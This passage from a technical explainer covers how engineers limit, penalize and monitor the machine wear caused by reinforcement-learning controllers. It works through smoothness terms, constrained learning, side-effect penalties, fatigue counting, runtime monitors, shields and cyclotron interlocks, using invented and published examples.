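The uncertainty in the difference is about 2.5 starts after five days each, so a difference of 4 could be chance. After 45 days each, the uncertainty falls to about 0.84, and a difference of 4 is very unlikely to be chance. Warm and cool spells last several days, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger than these figures. Even so, engineers can detect in a few weeks a difference that would take years to show up as a failed compressor.

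An engineer using the design of the cooling trials to test for wear should count equipment starts in the two hours after each changeover separately instead of discarding those hours, because the changeover itself may start or stop equipment. Luo and colleagues also retrained the model daily, so the alternating days tested a series of slightly different controllers. A good average across those days does not guarantee that the latest controller causes little wear.

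### Looking for surprises

All of these searches find breaches only of the requirements that engineers included in the score. If the score for the invented building had covered only room temperature and energy use, a falsification program could have run a million simulated days, including hundreds of thousands of mild ones, and reported no breach. The trials on the real plant would have found none either.

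Engineers can partly get around this by comparing the learned controller with the old one on everything they can measure, without deciding in advance what would be too much. The old controller provides a baseline for how the machine normally moves. For each actuator, they can add up the travel,

Σ |u_t − u_{t−1}|

and count the starts, the reversals and the hours spent near a limit. For parts under load, they can compare load spectra, which list how many load cycles of each size a part goes through. Rainflow counting produces this list from a record of the load.

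In an invented example, a pump shaft with m = 5 goes through these cycles each day:

| Stress range | Old controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MPa | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 40 MPa | 1,440 | 900 |
| 80 MPa | 0 | 300 |
| Total cycles | 21,440 | 6,200 |
| Relative damage | 1 | 7.2 |

The learned controller causes fewer than a third as many cycles as the old one, but its spectrum includes 300 large cycles, at 80 MPa, that the old controller never caused. These account for about nine-tenths of the damage, so an engineer who counted only cycles would wrongly think the learned controller gentler. The spectrum reveals the large cycles even if no one has set a limit on them.

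Such a comparison can also reveal constraints that are too strict. Luo and colleagues regularly compared their controller's decisions with those of the old program. Several times, the old program had taken actions that the constraints forbade the learned controller to take, so they worked with Trane to relax those constraints. They mainly wanted to check that the controller worked properly and see how it saved energy, but the same comparison would also have shown whether the number of starts was unexpected.

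Not every difference is a problem, because a learned controller that behaved exactly like the old one would save nothing. The colder condenser water in those trials made the tower fans work harder, as intended. Other differences arise by chance. If engineers compare 100 unrelated quantities at the usual 5% significance level, they should expect about five false alarms. It is more useful to rank the differences by how much they would shorten each part's life, then ask someone who maintains the machine about the largest.

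The comparison also depends on what the plant records. If a log holds one reading every five minutes, a three-minute compressor run between readings leaves no trace unless the chiller has its own start counter. Ordinary logs don't record the twisting of a shaft. The old controller may also be hard on the machine, so a learned controller that is equally hard on it will look normal.

If both controllers can run in the same simulator, engineers can give them the same weather and use an optimiser to search for the conditions in which the learned controller's starts or travel exceed the old one's by the largest factor. In the invented building, this search would move towards mild days, where the factor is 144 / 8 = 18. It would miss any wear that neither the simulator nor the list of measured quantities includes. For a new machine with no earlier controller, engineers would first have to write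 a simple conventional one to compare with the learned one.

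## How can unwanted side effects be specified?

If engineers discover that a controller starts a compressor too often, they can forbid the extra starts or reduce the reward for each one. They can also train the controller to change its commands gradually, which may prevent some wear they have not thought of. AI safety researchers have also tried to penalize side effects that nobody has listed.

### Direct limits

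The most specific method is to set a limit on a named quantity. Luo and colleagues set the 59 limits on commands and 24 on measurements mentioned earlier, including the two-hour rule for switching chillers.

The controller could always respect the limits on commands because it discarded forbidden commands before choosing among the rest. With only four values for each adjustable setpoint, the plant's twelve commands allowed about 10 million combinations, of which the limits permitted roughly 100,000.

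Limits on measurements are harder to respect because a temperature 15 minutes from now also depends on the weather and the building. The controller predicted each limited measurement with ten neural networks, which had learned from the same records but started from different random values. If μ is the average of their predictions, σ is the spread and u is the upper limit, the controller kept a command only if

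μ + σ ≤ u

Suppose the limit is 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.7 °F. A command passes if the spread is 0.2 °F and fails if it is 0.5 °F. The test accounts for disagreement among the ten networks, but not for an error they all share.

Some limits were complicated. One maximum temperature depended on six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the facility managers. Limits can also conflict. In an invented example, a plant switches off its second chiller an hour before the afternoon turns hot. The water will exceed its temperature limit unless the chiller restarts, but the two-hour rule forbids a restart. Such conflicts sometimes left Luo and colleagues' controller with no permitted command, and the engineers worked with Trane to resolve them.

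One way to avoid such conflicts is to replace a strict limit with a penalty for exceeding it. The facility managers tolerated small violations of the limits on measurements, but the researchers found it very hard to get specific penalty values from them. People who know that 46 °F is slightly too warm may not know how many kilowatt-hours are worth using to avoid it.

The engineers prevented chiller cycling mainly by using hand-written rules to set how many chillers ran. The trained model chose the other commands, which needed predictions only 5 to 15 minutes ahead.

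A direct limit protects only the part it covers. The trained model could still set how many cooling towers, condenser pumps and chilled-water pumps ran. Luo and colleagues do not list all 59 limits on commands, so the pumps may have had a similar limit. Without one, the controller could have switched a pump on or off every five minutes without breaking the limit for chillers.

### Smoothness terms

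Engineers who cannot list every harmful movement can ask for smooth commands in general. The best-known method is CAPS, which Mysore and colleagues introduced in 2020. It adds two penalties to the quantity that training tries to increase, J:

J − λ_T ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖

Here π(s) is the command that the policy gives in state s, and the double bars denote the distance between two commands. The temporal term, weighted by λ_T, penalizes a change in the command from one step to the next. The spatial term, weighted by λ_S, penalizes a difference between the command for state s_t and the command for s̄_t, a copy of s_t with random noise added. This noise is about as large as the expected sensor noise.

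The spatial term would help with the valve that moved because of thermometer noise. With a gain of 20% per °C and noise of 0.05 °C, the two commands differ by about 0.8% of the valve's stroke on average. With a gain of 2% per °C, they differ by 0.08%, so the term favors the lower gain.

The CAPS terms depend only on the policy's own outputs, so the training algorithm can calculate exactly how to change the policy to reduce them. An engineer could instead lower the reward when commands change suddenly, but a policy learns about the reward indirectly, through another network's estimate of how much reward each command will bring.

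Mysore and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a task with no noise and almost no physics. The policy had to bring a number to a target by choosing how much to add to it at each step, so the ideal command was the remaining distance. Standard training produced policies that jumped between two extreme commands and oscillated around the target, while CAPS produced policies close to the ideal.

The power saving of almost 80% on the drone, mentioned earlier, is for CAPS relative to the research group's older learned controller. The new policies also had simpler rewards, so the smoothness terms may not account for the whole saving. On a simulated pendulum, CAPS cut one algorithm's high-frequency movement by about 85%, but the average reward fell from −146 to −188.

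Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the temporal term in CAPS can penalize steady movement as much as oscillation. A valve that moves through 0, 1, 2 and 3% changes by one point at each step, as does one that moves through 0, 1, 0 and 1%. CAPS penalizes both equally, although only the second valve reverses. Their method instead penalizes the difference between successive changes, which has a magnitude of 0 for the steady movement and 2 for the zigzag.

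When the task was to follow a cosine wave, the average reward was −16.6 with standard training, −20.7 with CAPS and −14.2 with the new method. CAPS gave the smallest changes in command, but it smoothed the movement so much that the policy followed the wave badly.

Lee and colleagues also adjust the penalty so that it works for commands of any scale, which could be a disadvantage for limiting wear. Their formula gives a penalty of about 4.9 for a movement of +15 followed by −10, and about 3.8 for +3 followed by −2. The larger zigzag is five times the size, but its penalty is only 1.3 times as large. If it causes five times the stress and the fatigue exponent m is 5, each cycle does 3,125 times the damage.

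### Newer smoothness methods

Two methods from 2026 smooth commands more strongly and usually lose little reward. In ASAP, Kwak and Hwang replace CAPS's artificially altered readings with real experience. They train the policy to predict its next command from the preceding state, then penalize the difference between the prediction and the command it gives. They also use the temporal term from Lee and colleagues.

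In simulated tasks, ASAP reduced a standard score for high-frequency movement by an average of 43.3% with one training algorithm and 27.9% with another. On a one-legged hopping robot, the score fell by 89.5% and the reward by about 7%, though the reward varied so much between runs that this loss could be due to chance. A simulated arm reached its targets more accurately, with an average error of 0.62 cm compared with 0.90 cm. When the arm had to lift a cube, however, the policy learned poorly in some training runs, perhaps because smoothing made it try too few different movements.

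CATS, from Ahn and colleagues, uses only a temporal term. The researchers prove that this also limits how differently the policy responds to some similar states. Suppose two states, with valve commands of 40% and 46%, occur equally often and both lead to a state with a command of 43%. The temporal term pulls each command towards 43%, and therefore towards the other. Their result is

L_S ≤ 2 L_T

L_T is the average squared change from one command to the next, here 3² = 9. L_S is the average squared difference between the commands for two states drawn at random from those that lead to the same next state. Half of the draws pick the same state twice, so the difference is zero. The other half pick two states whose commands differ by 6, so L_S is 6²/2 = 18, exactly the limit. The proof does not cover similar states that never lead to the same next state.

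CATS gradually increases the penalty's weight during training, so the policy learns the task before it learns to be smooth. The score for high-frequency movement fell by 63.2% on average. Rewards were higher than with a constant penalty in five of six comparisons. CATS also gave smoother commands than ASAP, but the researchers tuned CATS for these tests and used existing settings for ASAP, which may have favored CATS.

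Ahn and colleagues then tested policies on a real robot arm. It had to reach a point and stay close to it for a second, or place a cube on a table:

| Training method | Stayed within 10 cm | Stayed within 5 cm | Placed the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 4 of 10 |
| CAPS | 18 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 10 |
| CATS | 26 of 36 | 6 of 36 | 5 of 10 |

In simulation, all three methods kept the arm within 10 cm of the target every time, but on the real arm, the standard policy oscillated too much to stay near it. Smoothness can therefore improve performance as well as protect hardware. However, the researchers tested only one policy per method on each task and did not measure motor temperature or gear wear.

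### Smooth commands that cause damage

Smooth commands can still be harmful. Yu and Lee (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV*, used both CAPS terms to train policies for a simulated drone and found that the policies sometimes commanded excessive thrust to correct errors quickly. The terms penalize only differences between commands, so a motor running steadily at full power incurs no penalty.

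Yu and Lee added a third term, the distance between the command and a normal value. For a drone weighing 2.15 kg, the normal thrust of each of the four rotors is a quarter of the weight, or about 5.3 newtons. They report no comparison with and without this term, so its separate effect is unknown. The term also requires a sensible normal value, which is easy to find for a hovering drone but harder for a cooling plant whose load changes all day.

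The usual smoothness score can be misleading too. It multiplies the size of each vibration in the command by its frequency and adds up the results. Suppose one controller's commands vibrate 10 times a second with a size of 1, and another's 4 times a second with a size of 2. The second gets the better score because its total is lower (4 × 2 = 8, against 10 × 1 = 10). But if stress is proportional to the size of the vibration and m is 5, the damage per second is proportional to 10 × 1⁵ = 10 for the first and 4 × 2⁵ = 128 for the second. The second controller therefore wears out the part almost 13 times as fast, even without resonance.

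Smoothness terms also suit valves and motors better than compressors, because a compressor can't be started gently. These terms can discourage frequent switching, but an engineer would get a clearer result by counting the starts.

### Charging for wear

Ahmed and colleagues counted starts and penalized their heat-pump controller for each one. A fixed penalty is simple, but someone has to choose its size before training, and it does not guarantee any particular number of starts.

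Constrained reinforcement learning works the other way round. Engineers set the amount of wear they will accept, and the training algorithm finds the price. If J_R is the expected reward, J_C is the expected wear and d is the most wear allowed, the algorithm looks for the policy that maximizes

J_R − λ (J_C − d)

The price λ is a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the algorithm raises λ if the policy caused too much wear and lowers it if the policy stayed below the limit, but never lets it fall below zero:

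λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))

Here η controls how quickly the price changes.

Suppose an invented plant saves 2n − 0.05n² euros a day on electricity by starting its compressor n times, and the owner allows eight starts a day. With η = 0.05, and with the policy fully adapting to each new price, training goes like this:

| Round | Price per start | Starts a day | Daily saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.00 | 20 | €20.00 |
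| 2 | €0.60 | 14 | €18.20 |
| 3 | €0.90 | 11 | €15.95 |
| 4 | €1.05 | 9.5 | €14.49 |
| Final | €1.20 | 8 | €12.80 |

The final price means that allowing slightly more starts would save about €1.20 per extra start. The limit is therefore too strict if a start uses up €0.02 of the compressor's life and too generous if it uses up €2. This could help facility managers who can judge whether a plant is running acceptably but cannot put a price on a violation.

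Bohez and colleagues used a multiplier to train the low-effort cart-pole policy described earlier. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) also uses multipliers, to enforce limits on the state of a simulated nuclear plant that has to follow changes in electricity demand. The method broke these operating limits less often, and by smaller amounts, than the alternatives tested, but the limits did not measure accumulated wear.

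A limit on expected wear restricts only the average. A controller that starts a compressor 144 times on one mild day and not at all on the next 17 days averages eight starts a day. This pattern may be acceptable for a bearing that wears a little with each start, but it could overheat the starter. To ration its starts, the controller also needs to know how many it has already made. The limit also becomes less reliable the more real conditions differ from those in which the policy was trained.

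### A wind farm with a load limit

Åstrand and colleagues, at the Technical University of Denmark, used a penalty to limit fatigue itself. They simulated three wind turbines in a row, with the wind blowing straight down the row. As in the two-turbine test described earlier, the learned controller could turn a front turbine to steer its wake past the next one. Turning the front turbine reduces its power output and can change the loads on the blades.

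Each turbine had its own policy, which chose an angle of up to 30° to either side of the wind. The policies sent a command every ten seconds, and a turbine could turn by at most 0.25° a second. The researchers compared the farm with a conventional one in which each turbine maximized only its own power. The reward for power was

P_learned / P_conventional − 1

so 8% more power earned 0.08.

The wear to be limited was fatigue where the turbine's blades join the hub, caused by the blades bending back and forth in the wind. It was measured as the damage equivalent load. Simulating the blades in detail at every training step would have been too slow, so a small neural network trained on such simulations estimated the load instead. Its inputs were the turbine's angle and the wind speed and turbulence in four parts of the rotor, averaged over ten minutes.

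The penalty compared the highest load on any turbine under the learned policies with the highest under the conventional controller. If the increase Δ exceeded a cap Δ_max, the policies lost the difference:

penalty = Δ_max − Δ

The policies received no penalty if the increase stayed below the cap. The researchers trained policies with caps of 10, 20 and 30%, and others with no cap. If Δ is in percentage points, as their description suggests, a 13% increase with a 10% cap reduces the reward by 3, far more than the 0.08 added for producing 8% more power. To keep training stable, they prevented the total reward from falling below −10.

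During training, the policies with caps of 20 and 30% generally learned to stay within them after about 30,000 steps. Those with a cap of 10% kept incurring penalties for much longer. The researchers then tested one set of policies for each cap in a 3,000-second simulation with turbulence that was not used in training. All of them produced more power than the conventional controller. Policies with looser caps generally produced more power, but the 10% policies exceeded their cap and produced more than the 20% policies.

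Åstrand and colleagues suspect that the 10% policies operated so close to the cap that unfamiliar turbulence pushed them over it. Another possible reason is that each policy received the farm's average wind speed and direction and its own turbine's angle, but not the load estimate. It could learn in training which angles usually kept the load down, but it could not detect that the load was too high and turn the turbine back. With only one test simulation for each cap, the result shows that a policy can break its cap, but not how often.

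Even a policy that respects its cap may shorten a blade's life considerably. Engineers often use an m of about 10 for glass-fibre blades. With that value, if the damage equivalent load stayed 10% higher, fatigue damage would build up about 2.6 times as fast (1.1¹⁰). At 20% the factor is 6.2, and at 30% it is 13.8. Whether that matters depends on how much spare life the blades have.

Comparing only the highest loads can also miss a large increase at a single turbine. Suppose the three turbines have loads of 60, 100 and 90 units under the conventional controller and 105, 108 and 100 under the learned one. The highest load has risen by only 8%, so there is no penalty, although the front turbine's load has risen by 75%. This did not happen in the test, where, without a cap, the front turbine's load fell and the next turbine's rose. A separate cap for each turbine would rule out such an increase.

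The penalty also covers only one kind of wear. The policies could turn the turbines by up to 2.5° every ten seconds, but the reward included no penalty for wear on the motors and gears that turn them. A controller could therefore protect the blades by working the motors and gears harder.

The wind-farm benchmark WFCRL, described earlier, uses a simpler measure of load. The faster of its two simulators does not calculate the forces inside a blade, so the benchmark penalizes a proxy based on the wind at the rotor. A proxy is quick to calculate, but one that does not count load cycles can miss fatigue. For example, a load that swings between 0 and 100 units has the same average as one that swings between 40 and 60, but with m = 10, each of the larger swings does almost 10 million times as much damage.

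### Penalties for effects nobody listed

All of these methods require engineers to choose what to limit. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase while carrying a box across a room, because it is rewarded only for moving the box. Engineers could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could damage many other things in the room. The paper suggests penalizing a robot's impact on its surroundings in general, for example by comparing the result of its actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing.

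Unwanted side effects are hard to specify because impact is hard to measure. If every change is penalized, the robot will avoid useful changes too, or try to stop people from changing anything. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes penalizing only actions that make it harder or impossible to reach situations the robot could have reached if it had done nothing. The penalty for moving a chair is small because the robot can move it back, while the penalty for breaking a vase is larger because the break permanently rules out every situation with an intact vase.

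If a robot is penalized for departing from the starting situation, it may interfere with harmless changes that it did not cause. If it is instead penalized for departing from what would have happened had it never acted, it may undo its own good work. For example, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had not acted. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the effects of each action with those of doing nothing at that moment.

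*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) measures lost abilities instead. The designer gives the program some additional goals, and the program estimates how well it could achieve each of them after an action a and after doing nothing, ∅. The new reward is

r(s, a) − (λ / K) Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

Here r is the ordinary reward, Q_i is the total future reward the program could earn by pursuing goal i from then on, K is a scaling factor and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program only has to remain able to pursue the additional goals, not actually pursue them, and this usually means leaving its surroundings intact.

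### Would gradual wear register?

To apply the formula to the invented chiller, suppose the only additional goal is to keep the building cool, with a reward of 1 for every five-minute step in which the rooms are comfortable. Suppose also that the compressor can last another ten years at eight starts a day. Each extra start then brings the compressor's failure three hours closer, which removes 36 steps of cooling from the end of its life.

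On a mild day, the learned controller stops the compressor while the building still needs some cooling, so the compressor soon has to start again. Whether the formula penalizes that early stop depends on three choices:

| Simulator | Discount factor γ | Meaning of "do nothing" | Penalty for an early stop, before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressor never wears | any | leave the compressor running | no penalty for wear |
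| Compressor wears | 0.99 | leave the compressor running | practically zero |
| Compressor wears | 0.99999934 | leave the compressor running | about 18 steps |
| Compressor wears | 0.99999934 | compressor off | zero |

If the simulator does not model wear, an extra start changes no future ability, so the formula misses the damage. If the simulator does model wear, the result depends on the discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward one day away counts for about 6% of an immediate one, and a reward ten years away counts for almost nothing. For the reward ten years away to count for half as much as an immediate one, γ has to be about 0.99999934, and the 36 lost steps then count as about 18.

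The definition of "do nothing" is just as important. If it means leaving the compressor as it is, the early stop is penalized because it makes another start necessary. If it means sending an "off" command, the early stop is the same as doing nothing and gets no penalty. The restart gets little penalty either, because the program compares starting now with starting one step later, and both need one start. The controller could then cycle all day with almost no penalty. "Off" is an even less suitable baseline for a drone in flight, because it would stop the motors.

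With suitable choices, the penalties count gradual wear and add it up correctly. A day with 144 starts would use as much of the compressor's life as 18 days under the old program, and the penalties would reflect that. But an engineer who has put compressor wear into the simulator has already thought of it, and could penalize each start directly.

The general methods might still help if a simulator models many kinds of wear and nobody has worked out which ones a controller will cause. A goal such as "be able to run at full power in ten years" would cover a worn bearing, a cracked shaft and a burnt-out motor without naming them. But training would have to estimate effects ten years ahead accurately enough to detect the effect of a single start, which is much harder than counting starts.

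Published results come from simpler settings. Both methods avoided most of the side effects in small grid worlds designed to test for them. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. With only one randomly generated additional goal, the program completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead. This is encouraging because nobody had to specify which patterns to protect. But these side effects were visible changes that happened soon after an action, and the worlds contained no parts that slowly wore out.

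### Comparing the methods

| Method | What engineers must know | Likely cost | How a controller could comply and still cause damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct limits | Which quantity is harmful, and how much is safe | Lost savings if limits are too strict, or no permitted command if they conflict | Wearing out a part that has no limit |
| Smoothness terms | Which commands to smooth, and how strongly | Slow or inaccurate responses | Steady extreme commands, or a few large swings |
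| Charges or caps on wear | How commands cause wear, and a price or an acceptable amount | Some energy savings or output | Exploiting errors in the wear estimate, or moving wear to another part |
| General penalties | How the machine changes over years, and what "do nothing" means | Useful changes may also incur penalties | Damage that the simulator omits or that comes too far in the future |

Smoothness terms need the least knowledge of how a particular machine fails, and they have the best test results on real hardware. They are a sensible default for robots and drones, where a policy sends too many commands for anyone to review individually. They do not restrict the size of commands, so engineers should also add limits on size.

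For equipment that switches on and off, a direct limit such as a minimum-cycle timer is usually better, because it needs no model of wear. Penalizing wear makes more sense when some extra wear is worth accepting and engineers can estimate it well, as they often can for turbine blades. They can also combine the methods, for example by penalizing each start and keeping a timer in case the policy's estimate of the penalty is wrong.

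## How can side effects be monitored and stopped in operation?

A controller may wear out a part that even carefully chosen limits and penalties don't cover. To notice the wear before the part fails, engineers have to measure it while the machine is running.

### What to count

A compressor needs only a counter for starts. A valve needs two counters, one for total distance traveled and one for reversals. Sensor noise can make a still valve seem to reverse thousands of times a day, so a reversal should count only if the valve moves back by more than a set amount, such as 0.5% of its stroke. Where possible, the counters should use the valve's measured position rather than the commanded one, because a slow valve cannot follow every command.

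A frequency spectrum shows how fast a command oscillates, which totals do not, so engineers can use it to check for oscillations near one of the machine's natural frequencies. They need more than two readings per oscillation. The racing drone's commands oscillated about 330 times a second. A log with 100 readings a second would show them oscillating about 30 times a second, and an engineer would look for the wrong cause.

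Vibration and temperature sensors measure how the machine responds, so they can reveal resonance or overheating that the command log does not show. However, they may give a warning only after damage has begun, whereas a start counter shows excessive cycling on the first day.

### Fatigue used so far

For a part under varying load, a program can do rainflow counting while the machine runs. Whenever the load changes direction, the program checks whether a cycle is complete and, if so, adds the fraction of the part's life that the cycle used to a running total. The largest cycles take the longest to complete. If a machine runs for three months without stopping, the cycle from standstill to full load and back stays open for three months, so the program should provisionally include it in the total.

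*FLOAT* (2026), which deals with the towers of floating wind turbines, applies rainflow counting and Miner's rule to stress records from either monitoring or simulation. *Data-Driven Surrogate-Model for Real-Time Loads Prediction in Floating Wind Farms* (2026) also corrects each cycle for its mean load. A common form of this correction, named after Goodman, is

S₀ = S / (1 − S_mean / S_u)

where S_u is the stress at which the metal breaks in a single pull. Under the learned controller, the invented pump shaft has a stress range of 80 MPa and a mean stress of 40 MPa. If S_u is 600 MPa and the tests behind the shaft's life curve had a mean stress of zero, the corrected range is about 86 MPa. With m = 5, the shaft then lasts about 250 days instead of 353. A live counter without the correction would miss almost 30% of the damage.

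Engineers cannot put a strain gauge everywhere, but a model can use the available measurements to estimate the load elsewhere. *FLOATBench* (2026) provides simulated data for training such models. Each simulation of a floating turbine produces 88 records, each with ten readings a second, from which the researchers calculate fatigue damage at 30 sections of the tower. One simulation takes about half an hour, so a live monitor would more likely use a fast model trained on the results.

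Such a model would have the same gaps as its data. Ten readings a second are too few to show fast vibrations. The simulated wind and waves always come from the same direction, so the model might be wrong when waves hit the tower from the side. Errors in load also grow when engineers convert load to damage. With m = 5, a load estimate 10% too low gives a damage estimate about 41% too low.

### From a yearly budget to a daily alarm

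Suppose the owner of the invented pump wants its shaft to last 20 years. The shaft may then use 5% of its life each year, which gives a daily allowance of

1 / (20 × 365) ≈ 0.0137%

| | Old controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Share of life used each day | 0.0015% | 0.28% |
| Compared with the daily allowance | 0.11 times | 21 times |
| Time to use one day's allowance | about 9 days | about 70 minutes |
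| Time to use one year's budget | about 9 years | about 18 days |

An alarm set at the daily allowance would sound within 70 minutes of the learned controller taking over, although the stress never exceeds 40% of the trip level.

One part can last several times as long as another, seemingly identical one, so engineers usually divide the calculated life by a safety factor. With a factor of 5, the allowance falls to 0.0027% a day. The old controller still uses only 54% of it, and the alarm sounds after the learned controller has run for 14 minutes.

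Without the safety factor, the owner might set the daily alarm at three times the allowance, because one busy day is no reason to act. The learned controller would exceed that limit in three and a half hours. But a controller that used 0.02% of the shaft's life every day would never set off the alarm, and the shaft would last less than 14 years. Another alarm on the running total would detect this, because after 100 days the controller would have used 2% of the shaft's life, more than the 1.37% the budget allows.

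### Timing rules and unfamiliar conditions

A runtime monitor is a program that checks stated requirements while the machine is running. Engineers can write them in signal temporal logic, as they do for falsification. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, gives an example for an oven. Whenever the temperature x rises above 400 °F (about 204 °C), it must fall below 400 °F within one second and stay there for at least ten:

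G( x > 400 → F_[0,1] G_[0,10] ( x < 400 ) )

G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment", within the seconds given in brackets. A falsification search can use the whole run, but a live monitor may have to wait for more data. If the oven stays too hot for more than a second, it breaks the rule. If it cools after half a second, the monitor needs another ten seconds to confirm that the oven has met the rule.

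A monitor can check a rule about past events immediately. For example, it needs only a clock to check that a compressor has not started in the last 15 minutes, and it can do this before the next start. A rule for detecting slow damage has to refer to a running total, such as the number of starts this week or the amount of fatigue life used.

Engineers can also install a detector of unfamiliar conditions, which compares current readings with those in the training data. Suppose outdoor temperature and cooling load usually rise together, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. If z₁ and z₂ are their distances from average, in standard deviations, one measure of unfamiliarity is the Mahalanobis distance d:

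d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

On a warm day with a high load, temperature (z₁) and load (z₂) might both be 1.5 standard deviations above average, and d is about 1.5. On a cool day with a high load, z₁ is −1.5 and z₂ is +1.5, and d rises to about 6.7 because the combination is unusual, even though neither reading is unusual by itself. A plant could, for example, return to its old controller whenever d exceeds 4.

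A detector of unfamiliar conditions cannot catch damage that happens in conditions the program was trained on, so it would not have helped the invented building. That building's program had probably been trained on plenty of mild weather and had learned to cycle the compressor in it.

### False alarms

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if it checks often and real problems are rare. Suppose a plant has four harmful episodes a year, and the detector finds 95% of them, or 3.8 a year. Under normal conditions, each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. With one check a minute, the number of false alarms a year is about

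525,600 × 0.001 ≈ 526

Only 3.8 out of about 530 alarms, or 0.7%, are then real. Operators would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. One check a day would produce about 0.4 false alarms a year, and 91% of all alarms would be real if the check still found 95% of the episodes.

Daily checks on a running total therefore work well for wear that takes weeks to matter. A drone whose motors can burn out in minutes needs frequent checks, so each check must have a much lower false alarm rate. Engineers can require several alarms in a row, but this helps less than they might expect because unusual weather may cause a false alarm every minute for an entire afternoon.

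### Changing, blocking or replacing a command

Monitors only report problems. Engineers have several ways to intervene automatically:

| Method | What triggers it | Can it detect slow damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limiter | The command changes faster than allowed | No, though it caps total travel |
| Safety filter | A model predicts that the command would lead to a broken limit | Not usually, because it looks only a short time ahead |
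| Shield | The command is forbidden or too risky in the present state | Yes, if the state includes a record of wear |
| Simplex | The command could take the machine beyond the point where a fallback controller can recover it | Only if engineers add a wear total as a trigger |

A rate limiter that lets a valve move by 1% of its stroke per second caps its travel at 864 full strokes a day. At 0.1% per second, the cap is about 86 strokes, but the valve then needs almost 17 minutes to open fully. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) points out that such a limit has no effect on changes smaller than the maximum, so a valve can still move back and forth slightly all day.

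A safety filter changes a command as little as possible. The kind that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues study looks for the command u that minimizes

‖u_policy − u‖²

among all commands after which a model predicts that the machine can stay within its limits. If the policy's command is already safe, it passes unchanged. In one simulation, the researchers made a cart move rapidly back and forth without breaking any limit, and the filter did not intervene. Another version, which also penalized rapid changes, did slow the cart down. The researchers consider that unnecessary interference, but an engineer trying to protect the cart's gears would prefer it. Adding a yearly wear budget to the filter's limits would not help much either. Their filter for a real drone looked ten steps ahead, or 0.4 seconds.

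A shield can block a command before it takes effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a module that modifies or rejects unsafe actions, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that it must leave permitted actions unchanged. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of every action in every state in advance, then blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001. Its demonstrations are small grid worlds where a program must avoid lava or an opponent.

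A shield can enforce a limit of eight compressor starts a day if the state includes the number of starts so far that day. This multiplies the number of states by nine, since the count runs from zero to eight. If the shield blocks the ninth start, the building may have no cooling for the rest of the day. It would be better to block the controller's stop command after the eighth start for as long as the building needs cooling, while still letting the safety trips stop the compressor.

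The Simplex architecture switches to another controller instead of correcting single commands. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path along a pavement. A learned controller normally steers. At each step, a decision module predicts where the learned controller's command would take the robot. A conventional fallback controller takes over if the robot would leave the region from which the fallback can safely bring it back to the path.

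*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of this system that chooses between several fallback controllers and adapts the region to current conditions. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than 10% of the time between commands. But the region describes the robot's distance from the path and its heading, not the state of its gears, so a learned controller could keep jerking the steering near the middle of the path without triggering a switch to a fallback.

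### Extra interlocks on a cyclotron

In *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2*, Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues (2025) tested extra interlocks around a learned controller on a real cyclotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland. They trained policies on the cyclotron, which accelerates protons on a spiral path between magnets. Every ten seconds, the policy set 14 values: the currents in 12 small coils, the current in the main coil and one accelerating voltage. The reward favoured a well-timed beam with few lost protons and penalized large currents in the small coils.

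The researchers kept the laboratory's standard protection and added interlocks for three conditions:

- The measurements of the beam's timing were invalid or out of range.
- Beam losses exceeded set thresholds, or their readings were undefined.
- The current of the extracted beam differed from its nominal value by more than 20%.

When one of these interlocks was triggered, the system returned to the last valid command, with a small change so that it would not keep oscillating around the same point. If this did not restore the beam within the time allowed, another interlock halted learned control. The machine then stayed in a safe mode until the beam current had remained within 20% of its nominal value for at least 40 seconds. The system logged the time, type and cause of every event.

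The researchers trained policies for five configurations, which differed in how many turns the protons made before leaving the machine:

| Turns | Starting point for training | Interlock events | Events after the policy had settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | Untrained | 21 | 3 |
| 73 | Trained on a model of past operation | 12 | 0 |
| 74 | Policy for 73 turns | 51 | 3 |
| 89 | Untrained | 0 | 0 |
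| 60 | Untrained | 4 | 1 |

Only seven of the 88 events came after a policy had settled, so most of them resulted from learning on the real machine. The researchers limited the risk by training at a low beam current of 20 microamperes. They also penalized interlock events in the reward to train the policies to avoid them.

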